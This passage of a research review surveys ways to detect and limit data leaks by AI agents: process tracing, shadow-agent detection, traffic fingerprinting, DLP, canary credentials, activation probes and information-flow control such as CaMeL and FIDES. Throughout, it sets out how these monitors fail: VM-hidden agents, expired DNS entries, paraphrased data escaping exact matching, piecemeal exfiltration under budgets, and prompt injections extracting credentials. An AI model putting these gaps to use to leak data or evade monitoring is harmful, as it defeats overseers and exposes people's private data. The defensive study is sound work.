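| Attacks or file chains tested | One attack | Two attacks | One chain, 120 times |

The running times aren't directly comparable, because Agent-Warden's come from a synthetic series of file and process operations instead of a working agent.

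In the Nx attack, the malicious script started the coding agents and then uploaded the results itself, so a monitor that followed only the agents and their descendants would have missed the upload. A label could have reached the script if the agents had saved their lists of files and the script had read them.

All three tools trace what an agent caused. A company worried about leaks might instead label its password files and track where the labelled data goes, which none of these tests tried. This would probably have the same problem as the rule "sensitive read, then outward send", because a support agent's correct emails would have the label too.

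### Finding agents that nobody approved

A company can't monitor an agent it doesn't know about. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested whether software can find unapproved agents on Windows computers. This is a version of the question of whether an agent or a user is acting, and answering it doesn't show whether an agent has leaked anything.

They argue that behaviour alone can't identify an agent. An agent typically keeps a connection to a remote service open and runs commands, but so does a program that installs software packages. For any agent, you can build what they call a behavioural twin, which runs the same script with the same commands and timing but connects to a service that isn't a language model.

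The argument is simple enough to write down. Let β be everything a detector can observe about a program's behaviour, and let ι be the names of the program and the services it contacts. If an agent a and its twin b have the same β, then a detector f that uses only β must treat them alike:

β(a) = β(b), so f(a) = f(b)

The detector either misses the agent or flags its harmless twin, because the total variation distance between such agents and their twins in the earlier bound is 0 when the log omits ι.

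Canale and Soulis' software, Agent Detector, starts by identifying services by name, using a catalogue of 39 agent products and 184 entries for language model services. Its main rule flags a program that connects to one of these services and has also started a shell. It also looks for installed products, settings and traces of past use. It never reads prompts or files and never blocks anything, but it shows the user a notice that they have to acknowledge.

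The researchers compared it with three simpler detectors on one Windows laptop. They tested 12 synthetic agents, which contacted mostly real services with invalid keys and ran harmless commands, and nine harmless programs: three twins, five ordinary developer tasks, and a script that had inherited an AI-related setting. They ran each agent and program five times and counted it as flagged if a detector caught it in most runs.

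| Detector | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known agent programs | 0 | 0 |
| A script runner with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The detector that relied on names could not detect homemade agents, because they have no product name. Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a routine package installation, a false-positive rate of 44%. On the researcher's laptop, the broader rule also flagged the code editor and the Windows desktop.

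Agent Detector's perfect score is limited evidence of its accuracy, because the researchers corrected two of its rules after it failed on five of these same test programs. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents. Even if the nine harmless programs were a random sample of what people run, zero false alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 34%.

### Why an hourly scan misses agents

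Agent Detector had an advantage in that test because it scanned each agent within seconds of the agent starting. In normal use, it scans once an hour.

Windows records the IP address of each connection, but many model providers share their addresses with unrelated websites. To identify the provider, Agent Detector checks a list of names the computer recently looked up. In the test, the providers' entries expired after one to five minutes. An agent that keeps its connection open doesn't look up the name again, so once the entry expires, the detector can no longer identify the provider.

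The researchers ran agents that held connections to four such providers for six minutes and scanned them every 15 seconds. All the agents stayed connected, but only 168 of the 288 scans identified the service, and none did after the first five minutes. Anthropic publishes an address range reserved for its service, so connections to it remain recognisable.

Agents that connect only now and then are also easy to miss. One test agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. Scans at random moments found it 15 times out of 40. Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, and one that reached its model through an intermediary that wasn't in the catalogue.

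A continuous log would catch many of these cases. Windows' Sysmon tool can record each process that starts and each domain name it looks up, so a company could search for programs that looked up a model provider and then started a shell. Canale and Soulis suggest this but didn't test it. The log would produce much more data than an hourly scan that takes 0.15 seconds, and more of it would describe what employees do. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that even the hourly results form a timeline of when each person works with an agent.

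### What encrypted traffic reveals

Canale and Soulis leave open whether a richer description of behaviour could distinguish agents from their twins. Such a description might include the timing and size of encrypted messages, since a model's reply usually arrives in many small pieces.

*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) shows that traffic patterns can reveal what an agent is doing. Its classifier, AgentPrint, counts the packets and bytes that pass between a user and an agent in short intervals, but can't read the messages. When an agent creates an image, for example, the traffic shows a short text, a pause and then a large burst of data.

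The researchers trained AgentPrint on 50 specialised agents that run on ChatGPT. It identified the right agent 86.7% of the time, with an average F1 score of 0.866 (F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect). It had 94.1% accuracy in recognising which of five types of activity an agent was performing. Performance fell somewhat when the traffic included agents outside the 50, but the median F1 score stayed above 0.80.

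The traffic in the test was easier to interpret than traffic on an ordinary office network would be. The researchers wrote prompts that would reliably trigger each agent's special functions, and they assumed that a person uses one agent at a time with no other web traffic mixed in.

AgentPrint is an attack on users' privacy. The researchers guessed each person's type of occupation from the agents that person used over time. The correct category, out of 12, was among their top three guesses for 69.1% of 49 real participants. An eavesdropper could therefore learn something sensitive even if the agent leaked nothing.

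Identifying an agent doesn't help much with finding its leaks. AgentPrint distinguishes agents by their traffic, but a defender needs to distinguish a leaking session from a harmless session of the same agent. In the Ana Ruiz example, the two sessions differed by only 300 bytes.

The agents in the AgentPrint study also ran their tools on OpenAI's servers, so someone watching the user's connection would see the conversation with ChatGPT but not the request a tool sent to another company. An employer could notice an unusually large upload to the provider, but an employee who asks an agent to review a long document also produces one.

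Researchers have sometimes recovered the text itself from encrypted traffic. Canale and Soulis cite research that reconstructed 27% of AI assistants' responses from the lengths of the pieces in which they arrived. Providers now group pieces together or add padding, which is largely effective against that method, according to AgentPrint. Even when the method works, it recovers what the model wrote to the user, and leaked data usually leaves in a different message.

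### Microsoft Defender and local agents

Commercial security software has begun to treat agents as a separate category. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) announced in June 2026 that Microsoft Defender could discover more than 20 types of local agent. The announcement covers Windows and macOS, but Microsoft's documentation mentions only Windows.

Defender lists each agent with its user, its connectors and risky settings such as automatic approval of actions. It also maps what the agent could reach. In Microsoft's example, the ChatGPT desktop app has no cloud permissions of its own, but it runs on a device linked to an Amazon cloud account that can reach stored files and an encryption key. The map helps a company judge how much damage a leak could do, but it doesn't show whether the agent has accessed any of those files.

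Discovery depends on a list of supported products. The list covers the agents most employees are likely to install, but probably not homemade scripts, which Canale and Soulis consider the harder case.

Defender can also block an agent's action while it runs. It does this through hooks, which are points where the agent's software hands control to another program before or after a step. Microsoft lists two supported agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. According to the blog jeffreyappel.nl, Defender can inspect the traffic between some agents without hooks and their models, except when the agent uses certain newer or stricter connection methods.

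Hooks let Defender examine the result of a tool call before the agent acts on it, which gives Defender context that endpoint software usually lacks. But the protection looks for prompt injection, so it isn't designed to catch over-sharing or a thief with a stolen token.

Miller (2026), in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, calls the protected agents a "narrow but important range" and says the features were still in preview in June. Microsoft's announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so readers can't compare Defender with the research tools.

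### The OpenClaw hunting queries

Companies that use Defender can also search its records themselves. Microsoft's February 2026 guidance on OpenClaw includes seven queries, each covering the past 30 days.

| Query | What it finds | What it can't find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computers where a program's name or command line contains "openclaw" or one of two older names | Renamed copies and other agents |
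| 1b | The same names in cloud containers | Containers that don't report to Defender |
| 1c | Skills installed with OpenClaw's usual command, rarest first | Skills that someone copied in another way, and whether a skill is malicious |
| 2 | New or changed extensions in the VS Code editor | Which changes are harmful, since normal updates appear too |
| 3 | Connected applications with high privileges | Misuse of those privileges, and applications with lower ones |
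| 4 | OpenClaw opening a port that accepts incoming connections | Data that leaves over outgoing connections |
| 5 | OpenClaw starting a shell or download tool | Leaks through OpenClaw's own code, and the purpose of the command |

Five of the seven queries depend on product names. Queries 2 and 3 don't, but they also return activity unrelated to agents.

None of the queries searches for data exfiltration. Query 5 comes closest, because a leak may use a download tool such as curl, which can also upload data. But OpenClaw starts shells for ordinary work, so most results at a company that uses it will probably be harmless. Microsoft advises investigators to begin with commands that touch stored credentials, install packages or connect to unusual destinations.

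The queries are more useful for showing where OpenClaw and its skills are installed. An investigator who knows from query 1 which computers run OpenClaw can check what those computers sent, and query 1c may show a skill that only one employee has installed. Some of the queries need correcting first. As published, query 4 sorts by a column that the previous step removed, so it will probably return an error.

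### Virtual machines and cloud agents

Software on a computer can't normally record what happens inside a virtual machine on that computer, because the virtual machine has its own kernel, processes and connections. Canale and Soulis tested this by running an agent in WSL 2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. All four detectors missed the agent in every run.

The laptop also had Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine. When run with administrator rights, Agent Detector reported that the background service managing the virtual machine was active. That service runs whether or not anyone is using Cowork, so detecting it gives almost no information about the agent's work.

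Microsoft advises running OpenClaw only in an isolated environment, such as a dedicated virtual machine. A virtual machine limits what the agent can reach, but it also hides the agent from security software on the host. A company that follows the advice therefore has to install monitoring inside the virtual machine too, which Microsoft also recommends. On Linux, containers are easier to monitor because they share the host's kernel, so an eBPF program on the host can record their activity.

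The eBPF tools have another practical gap. Their developers tested all three on Linux, while many employees run agents on Windows or macOS laptops.

An agent that runs entirely in a provider's cloud leaves no processes or files on the employee's computer. GitHub's cloud coding agent, for example, edits code and runs tests on remote machines. If it sends a secret to an outside server, the data never passes through the company's network, and the employee's laptop could be switched off at the time. The provider may have a record of the connection, and GitHub's logs may show a change to the code.

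## Inspecting the data: content rules, planted credentials and running totals

Process and network records seldom show what an agent's email contained. Data loss prevention (DLP) software reads the message and looks for data that shouldn't leave the company. Companies originally used it to catch employees' mistakes and thefts, and Microsoft has extended its version to cover agents' actions.

### How DLP recognises sensitive data

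The simplest rules look for patterns. A US social security number, for example, has three digits, then two, then four. Some order numbers have the same format, so a rule can also require supporting evidence nearby, such as the word "employee" or a surname. Each additional piece of evidence raises the confidence level of the match.

Exact matching checks for a company's real data instead of anything in the right format. According to Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types*, the company uploads hashes of its customers' details, so the details stay private. When the software finds a number in the right format in an email, it hashes the number and checks whether the result matches an uploaded hash. An order number that resembles a social security number won't match, so exact matching raises fewer false alarms.

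Fingerprinting can detect documents based on standard forms. Microsoft's software converts the wording of a blank form, such as a patent application, into a code, then looks for that wording in outgoing documents. A company can require between 30% and 90% of the text to match, or all of it. A lower threshold catches more altered copies but causes more false alarms.

A sensitivity label is a tag such as "Confidential" that a person or program attaches to a file or email. A DLP rule can act on the label without examining the text, so labels are useful for information with no fixed format. In January 2026, however, customers found that Microsoft's Copilot Chat was using emails labelled confidential, despite a DLP rule that should have prevented it. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) attributes the failure to a coding error that affected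 the Sent Items and Drafts folders. DIGIT reports that Microsoft fixed the error and said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see.

### Why rewritten data escapes

In the session where the agent leaked Ana Ruiz's personal information, exact matching could have recognised her date of birth in the email to her landlord. If the agent had instead written that she was in her thirties and behind with her bills, the landlord would have learned much the same, but exact matching would have found nothing.

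Changing even one character of a text gives it a different hash. Software can allow for some changes (Microsoft's can ignore capitalisation and the hyphens in a number), but it can't anticipate every summary, translation or encoding that a language model might produce. Fingerprints have a similar weakness, because a summary doesn't contain the wording of the original form. Labels can also fail if the agent copies a paragraph from a labelled file into a new email and the label doesn't carry over.

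An agent often rewrites what it reads as part of its job, whereas a person who wants to avoid DLP has to rewrite the data deliberately. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on this kind of leak, notes that paraphrased content often escapes measures based on shared words. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026), annotators labelled 200 agent outputs and found usable sensitive content in 100 of them. Exact matching recognised 88 of those. It could miss quite a different share in a company's own traffic, depending on how often the agents copy text rather than reword it.

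Removing names and numbers doesn't solve the problem either. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested 20 prompts that identified someone through context, such as "a senior executive whose spouse works at a competitor". A small language model judged that 95% of the prompts identified the person or organisation, both before and after software removed names and other identifiers. The exact figure means little with only 20 prompts and one small model as judge, but the reason is convincing: the identifying relationship was what the prompt was about.

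A language model that reads the outgoing text can do better if it has the right instructions. *Beyond Refusal* (2026) found that two general safety classifiers almost never recognised leaks that depended on meaning, with F1 scores of 0.01 and 0.17. When models reviewed and edited their own answers for such leaks, the share of answers that leaked fell from 78% to 51% on average across 13 models.

Even if a system recognized sensitive data perfectly, its content rules would still cause false alarms. For example, a rule against sending dates of birth outside the company would also stop the internet provider from sending Ana Ruiz her own.

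### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake secret that a company leaves where a thief is likely to look. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so the company doesn't have to distinguish good uses from bad ones. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the broader idea to Lance Spitzner's work on honeytokens, which also included fake user accounts, files and database records.

A common planted credential is a fake key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Canarytokens' *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* suggests leaving one in a private code repository or on a developer's computer. AWS recognises the key, but it belongs to an account run by the security company Thinkst and has no permissions, so a thief can't do anything with it. If someone tries it, AWS logs the attempt and the person who planted the key receives an alert, which Amazon's logging can delay by 2 to 30 minutes. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for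 AWS Canarytokens* (2022) explains that the log includes the network address and the attempted operation.

Other canaries use different events, and each has its own harmless triggers.

| Event that raises the alarm | What the company needs | How honest work could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses the fake key | A service that logs the attempt | An agent tries every key it finds until one works |
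| Someone reads the fake entry | A password store that logs each read | An agent opens every entry to find the right one |
| The fake key appears in outgoing text | Software that reads the text | An agent sends a whole settings file to its model provider |

In the NordLayer case, a canary key in the settings file would have triggered an alert on its own only if someone had tried to use it. Software searching the assistant's outgoing text for the key could have found it in the first of the ten sessions.

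### How a canary exposed a theft

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an attack that the company detected with a planted credential. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, had put fake AWS keys among the secrets that GitHub stores for Grafana's repositories. In April 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in an automated GitHub workflow and stole some of these secrets. The attacker then ran TruffleHog, a tool that checks whether stolen keys work. TruffleHog sent AWS a request to identify the account that one of the fake keys belonged to, and that request set off an alarm.

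The alert showed Grafana where the attacker had got in, because the company had planted different keys in different places. Grafana says its staff contained the intrusion within minutes and found no unauthorised access to production systems or customer data. The attacker had tried to hide the theft by deleting their copy of the code and the records of the workflow runs, but these deletions couldn't undo a request to AWS.

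Defenders can also combine a canary with a record of who took it. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes planting fake settings files on a group of decoy servers. The servers record the address of whoever takes each file, and a separate alert shows when someone uses a key from that file.

These alerts can have high precision even when canaries catch few leaks. Suppose that at the invented company, with 10,000 sessions and 10 leaks a day, canaries catch three of the leaks and one harmless session also triggers an alert. Three of the four alerts are real, so precision is 75%. The earlier detector caught eight leaks, but its precision was about 4%.

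### When canaries mislead or miss

Honest people and agents also trip canaries. A handful of Grafana employees set some off while looking around, before the company had announced the canaries. Announcing canaries reduces such accidents but may also warn a dishonest employee.

Coding agents make this harder because they "read everything they can reach, including canaries" (Smith, 2026, *New Features*). Smith's company, Tracebit, sells canaries that raise an alarm when someone reads them, and its customers asked how to tell a developer's agent from an attacker's. Tracebit now lets a company list its approved agents, marks alerts that involve them, and configures those agents to avoid canaries. This should reduce false alarms, but if an approved agent were hijacked, its alerts would carry the same mark.

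Attackers can recognise some planted credentials. According to Grafana, TruffleHog identifies certain free canary keys without contacting AWS, so the check raises no alarm. This is one reason Grafana paid for a version that TruffleHog couldn't identify.

Most importantly, a canary can only reveal a leak that involves it. The remark about suing Volono Labs contains no credential, and a thief who takes one real password may never try the fake one beside it. The lack of an alert is therefore weak evidence that nothing has leaked.

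### A probe that reads the model's activations

*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026), a workshop paper from the University of California, Santa Cruz, combines canaries with two other methods. It studies prompt injection against an agent whose context contains credentials. The attacker may ask for a credential in encoded form or one piece at a time.

Their first method, called CIFT, reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. It aims to detect an attempt to obtain a credential before the model writes anything. A model processes text in order, so its activations at a password can't reflect a request that comes later. CIFT therefore reads the activations at the end of the prompt, after both the password and the request, in roughly the last quarter of the model's layers.

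For each layer, it measures how far the activations are from their usual values on 500 harmless prompts:

distance = √ Σ (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / (σᵢ² + 0.001)

Here zᵢ is one activation, and μᵢ and σᵢ² are its mean and variance over the harmless prompts. A change therefore counts for more in an activation that normally stays almost constant. A small neural network, trained on harmless and attacking prompts, uses the distances for all the monitored layers to classify a prompt as harmless or attacking.

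Chauhan and Revankar list four open models for these experiments: two sizes of Qwen-2.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.998 and flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. The best detector that read the model's output reached 0.90 and flagged 9%. The probe also stayed accurate when attackers asked for encodings missing from its training data, which makes sense because it runs before the model encodes anything.

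They then tested combinations of their methods on attacks from four public prompt-injection benchmarks and on 1,000 harmless prompts. The last column assumes that one prompt in 1,000 is an attack.

| Method | Attacks detected | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Search for canaries in the output | 30% | 0% | Unknown |
| Prototype without the probe | 71% | 0.8% | 8% |
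| Probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Complete prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 5% |

The canary search's precision is unknown because 1,000 harmless prompts are too few to measure a very low error rate. Zero false alarms in that sample would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 30 false alarms a day at the invented company. It is also unclear why the prototype without the probe did so much better than the canary search, since the prototype's other main component, the running total, isn't meant to catch attacks that finish in one turn.

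Chauhan and Revankar call these controlled laboratory results and warn that such a high AUROC needs independent replication. They knew where the credentials were in each prompt, and they haven't tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another. The prototype also doesn't cover credentials in tool-call arguments, which they describe as a severe blind spot. The tests therefore leave out most of the ways agents leak data, including emails, web requests and file uploads.

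Only someone with access to the model's internal activations can run the probe, such as a company that runs an open model on its own machines or a provider like Anthropic or OpenAI. A company that buys access to a hosted model receives the text but not the activations, so it would have to rely on its provider to run the probe.

### Canaries with a calibrated alarm

The second method, DP-HONEY, makes canaries that are harder to recognise. It counts how often each character follows another in real credentials of a given type, adds random noise to the counts, and generates fake credentials from the noisy counts. The noise limits how much any one real credential can influence the fakes. It doesn't guarantee that an attacker can't tell the fakes from real credentials, so Chauhan and Revankar also ran statistical tests for differences between them.

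The detector scores each output for how strongly it suggests a leaked canary. The researchers set the alarm threshold with conformal calibration, which uses scores from outputs known to be harmless. With 999 such scores and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold would be the 990th lowest score. A new harmless output then has at most about a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, provided it comes from the same kind of work as the calibration outputs. That condition may fail when an agent starts a new job.

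On a small set of scenarios, the detector had perfect precision and recall with or without calibration, and it caught 99% of single leaked canaries. Calibration raised coverage, the share of harmless outputs below the threshold, from 98.4% to 99.8%, against a target of 99%. Its main benefit was removing the need to tune the threshold by hand.

The chance of catching a thief also depends on how many fakes there are. If the context contains m real credentials and k canaries, and an attacker picks one at random, then

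chance of detection = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

where β is the share of leaked canaries that the detector misses. With five real credentials, five canaries and a β of 1%, the chance is 49.5%. Raising it to 90% would take 50 canaries. An attacker who takes every credential is certain to take a canary too, while one who can tell which key the agent actually uses may avoid them all.

The formula also suggests keeping the real credentials outside the context and having the agent's software add them only when it executes a tool call. Then m is zero, and every credential the model can reveal is a canary. The prototype stores its real credentials this way. Anyone who controls an agent's software can do the same, even with a hosted model.

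### Adding up small releases

A limit on each request can't stop an agent from leaking a large amount in small pieces. Suppose a company lets an agent send at most 10 customer records in one email and 30 in one session. The agent sends four emails with eight different records in each. Every email is under the limit, but the fourth would bring the total to 32, so a monitor that keeps a running total would stop it. The same applies to a secret that an agent sends in pieces, as in the *Silent Egress* experiment.

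Records are easy to count, but information in free text is not. Chauhan and Revankar's third method, NIMBUS, estimates how much each reply reveals about a secret. A trained model compares the reply with the true secret and 16 others, and assigns a probability p to the true one. The score, in bits, is

score = log₂(17 × p)

If the reply gives no clue, p is 1/17 and the score is 0. If it identifies the true secret with certainty, p is 1 and the score is about 4.09. NIMBUS adds up the scores over a conversation, removes suspicious parts of a reply when the total reaches 90% of a set budget, and blocks the reply at 100%.

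The main test used a budget of 10 bits. Two replies can score at most 8.18 bits, so it takes at least three to trigger a block. An agent could therefore reveal a complete password in one reply without exceeding the budget. NIMBUS needs the other methods to catch sudden leaks.

The researchers tested NIMBUS on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to leak a little information. It detected 90% of the conversations, on average at the ninth turn. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that judged each turn separately, detected 12%, and a canary detector detected 6%. NIMBUS missed conversations in which the leaks came early and stopped before the total reached the budget.

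Chauhan and Revankar built this very small test themselves and call it preliminary. With 45 detections out of 50, the true detection rate on similar conversations could be from about 78% to 97%. NIMBUS blocked nothing by mistake, but every conversation contained an attack, so the test gives little idea of how often a long, harmless conversation about passwords would use up the budget. The score only estimates how much has leaked, and the true amount may be higher, so the budget doesn't guarantee a limit.

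### How long to keep counting

Simpler forms of memory can also help. *NEXUS* (2026) tested a monitor on 120 sessions in which the harmful pattern was spread over several turns. In one session, the agent read a sensitive file, summarised it, and then sent the contents to an outside address. The monitor missed every critical turn when it checked each turn separately, but caught them all when it kept a record of which sensitive items the agent had already read. Because the sessions were designed so that no single turn revealed the problem, the result shows that detecting such leaks requires memory, but not how common they are.

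Many leaks happen too quickly for a running total to matter much. In the scripted multi-agent conversations of *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), 62.2% of first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns. The researchers found no evidence of sustained accumulation, but their counts show a slower leak afterwards. Later turns added about six or seven new disclosures each across all the conversations, and together accounted for nearly a third of the total.

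A budget that carries over from task to task will eventually run out in ordinary use. *PlanTwin* (2026) limits how much a cloud model may learn about each item, such as a document, and kept the same budgets through 58 tasks. By the end, the tasks had used up the budgets in all ten subject areas, and the software had withheld eight items entirely. The quality score for the agent's plans fell only from 0.773 to 0.767, so the limits did little damage in this test.

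If the running total covers only one session, an attacker can reset it by starting another session. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a support agent 10,000 slightly different questions, each designed to extract one sentence of a confidential audit. The paper recommends looking for long runs of similar requests and for users who repeatedly stay just below a quota.

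Companies already keep totals for their employees over longer periods. Microsoft gives the example of someone who prints one file one day and emails another the next. Its *Create and manage insider risk management policies* describes how the company's software compares the amount each person has sent out with what is normal for the organisation over the past 30 days, or for colleagues in similar jobs.

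Any company that can see what its agents send, and which agent sent it, could keep a similar total for each agent without access to the model. But an agent that works through an employee's account adds its activity to that person's total, and when several agents share one account, a slow leak by one of them may be hard to notice in their combined total.

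## How narrower access and destinations make leaks easier to see

Detectors look for leaks in what an agent does, without changing its permissions. A company can also reduce those permissions. When the agent's job involves fewer recipients, accounts and records, fewer leaks can pass for ordinary work.

At the internet provider in the earlier example, the support agent is allowed to email anyone, and it sometimes has a good reason to email a courier or a landlord. Suppose the company lets it email only the customer on the open ticket. The mail service then rejects the summary addressed to Ana Ruiz's landlord, and the rejection can serve as the alert, so nobody has to work out how unusual the recipient is.

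In a hypothetical deployment, 10 of 10,000 daily sessions leak data. Six of those sessions email it to someone other than the customer, but 500 harmless sessions also email other people. An alert on every such email would have a precision of 1.2%. If employees sent the 500 legitimate emails themselves and the agent were allowed to email only the customer, only the six leaks would trigger the alert, and precision would rise to 100%.

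At three minutes an email, those employees would need a combined 25 hours a day. Precision also stops being perfect if colleagues keep asking the agent to write to couriers, because a blocked email to a courier looks the same in the log as a blocked leak. The rule doesn't catch the other four leaks, in which the right customer receives something they shouldn't, such as an internal note. The rule also relies on the ticket system, so an attacker who can change a customer's address there can still redirect the email.

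### Identities, tokens, logs and approvals

Giving each agent its own account puts its name in the sign-in and audit logs, so a company can total what that agent sends and learn what is normal for it. The log should also name the person the agent is working for. The drawback is mostly administrative work, since someone has to create each account, pay for any licence and close the account when the company stops using the agent.

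An agent's token can be limited to one task and a short time. If the support agent's token covers only Ana Ruiz's tickets for the next ten minutes, the service can reject and record any attempt to open another customer's file. A thief who copies the token has little time to use it, unless they also steal whatever the agent uses to get new tokens.

Companies usually assign permissions by role because they can't reconfigure an employee's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because software can work out the necessary permissions from the text of their tasks. An agent can't misuse a credential it never receives, however capable it is. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the software's estimate can be too narrow or too broad, and *Authorization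 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may call for more access than the user intended.

A company can also limit how much data a tool returns. If the customer lookup left out dates of birth, Ana Ruiz's date of birth would never enter the agent's context.

A hijacked agent can alter its own logs more easily than logs written by the mail service or database. The service's logs also include requests from a thief who bypasses the agent. But they usually contain less about the agent's purpose, and the company depends on the vendor to write every record, which Microsoft failed to do for Copilot. If the token carries a task number that the service records, an investigator can match these logs to the agent's trace.

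Requiring approval adds a record of who accepted a transfer and what they saw, but it takes up the user's attention. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, limits how often it asks. By default, its agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project without permission, but they need permission to submit a computing job or write elsewhere in the user's home directory. The restriction on writing protects the agent's configuration, because an edit made there without asking could loosen the agent's permissions.

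### Accounts on permitted services

A list of permitted domains stopped every attempt in the *Silent Egress* tests but not the Cowork upload, which went to the attacker's account on a permitted service. Permitting most file stores, code hosts or mail providers creates the same gap, because anyone can open an account with them.

An account rule checks whose account a request will use. A tenant rule is broader and permits any account in the company's tenant, which is its separate area of a shared cloud service. Some cloud services enforce tenant rules at login. The company's proxy adds a list of permitted tenants to each login request, and the service refuses logins to any other tenant. The log then contains the account or tenant as well as the domain, so an upload to a stranger's account shows up as a violation even if its size and timing are normal.

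The proxy often has to decrypt the traffic to check the account, which exposes sensitive data to another system and can break some programs. A rule that works only at login may miss a request that carries an API key, such as the Cowork upload. Employees also work in the tenants of clients and suppliers, and each exception for those tenants adds another place where data can go.

### Labels that follow the data

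Information-flow control attaches a label to data and keeps it attached as the agent works. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes software that labels everything the agent reads, gives anything the agent derives from it a label at least as strict, and checks the labels before each tool call.

One part of the label records whether the data comes from a trusted source. Another lists who may read it. If the agent combines documents x and y into a text z, then

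readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

and the rule for sending z is

recipients ⊆ readers(z)

When an agent combines two documents, only people who could read both may receive the result. In Microsoft's example, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see it, has emailed Alex to ask about the figures. After the agent reads both emails, its reply has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could send him the reply without asking.

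Unlike a content filter, the label doesn't depend on wording, so a summary of the sales figures has the same readers as the figures.

Labels can become too strict. Suppose Ana Ruiz may read her tickets but only staff may read the note about her missed payments. If the agent reads both, the software labels everything the agent writes afterwards as staff-only, so the agent can't send her her own summary. Much of the research on agents tries to avoid this problem by keeping data out of the context of the model that plans the work.

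### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, splits the agent's work between two models. The planning model receives the user's request but no outside data, and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the outside data but can't call tools. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a separate interpreter runs the program, stores the data extracted by the quarantined model as labelled values, and checks them against a policy before each tool call.

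For Ana Ruiz's summary, the program would look up her address, fetch her tickets, have the quarantined model summarise them, and then email her the summary. Hidden text in a ticket could distort the summary but couldn't add a second email, because the planning model would have finished writing the program before the program fetched any tickets.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reran CaMeL on the banking part of the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks on each. Without policy checks, CaMeL completed 67% of harmless runs with GPT-5.2 and 71% with MiMo-v2.5. With the checks, it completed 37.5% with either model. The attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without checks and in none of 588 with them. In this test, separating the models therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the checks stopped the remaining few but reduced the number of completed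 tasks by almost half. Because there were so few tasks, the 37.5% has a margin of error of about 27 percentage points.

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. Both papers present a competitor to CaMeL and had to adapt or rerun its code, so CaMeL's developers might get better results.

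Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a decision based on secret data changes it, but not when the decision leaves it unchanged. For example, a program could set a variable to "yes" and change it to "no" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and keeps its public label, which reveals the high balance. This leaks a single yes-or-no answer, but CaMeL can retry a failed program, and an attacker could use the retries to extract more.

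The researchers' own agent, Randori, completed 75% of harmless runs with GPT-5.2 while enforcing its rules. It does better partly because its planner can declare in advance that it will trust certain data. Across three models, attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment a text file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

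### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes instead of writing the whole program first. FIDES hides untrusted data behind a variable name. The agent can pass the variable to a tool or have a quarantined model process it. The agent can also open the variable, but its context then becomes untrusted and it can no longer take some actions.

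Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed without an attack, and how many attacks succeeded in a separate test. The attack counts leave out cases they judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 152 |
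| Ordinary, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 64% | 50% | 65% | 64% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 0 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. But averaged over the four areas, it completes only 50% of tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. A better model reduces the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

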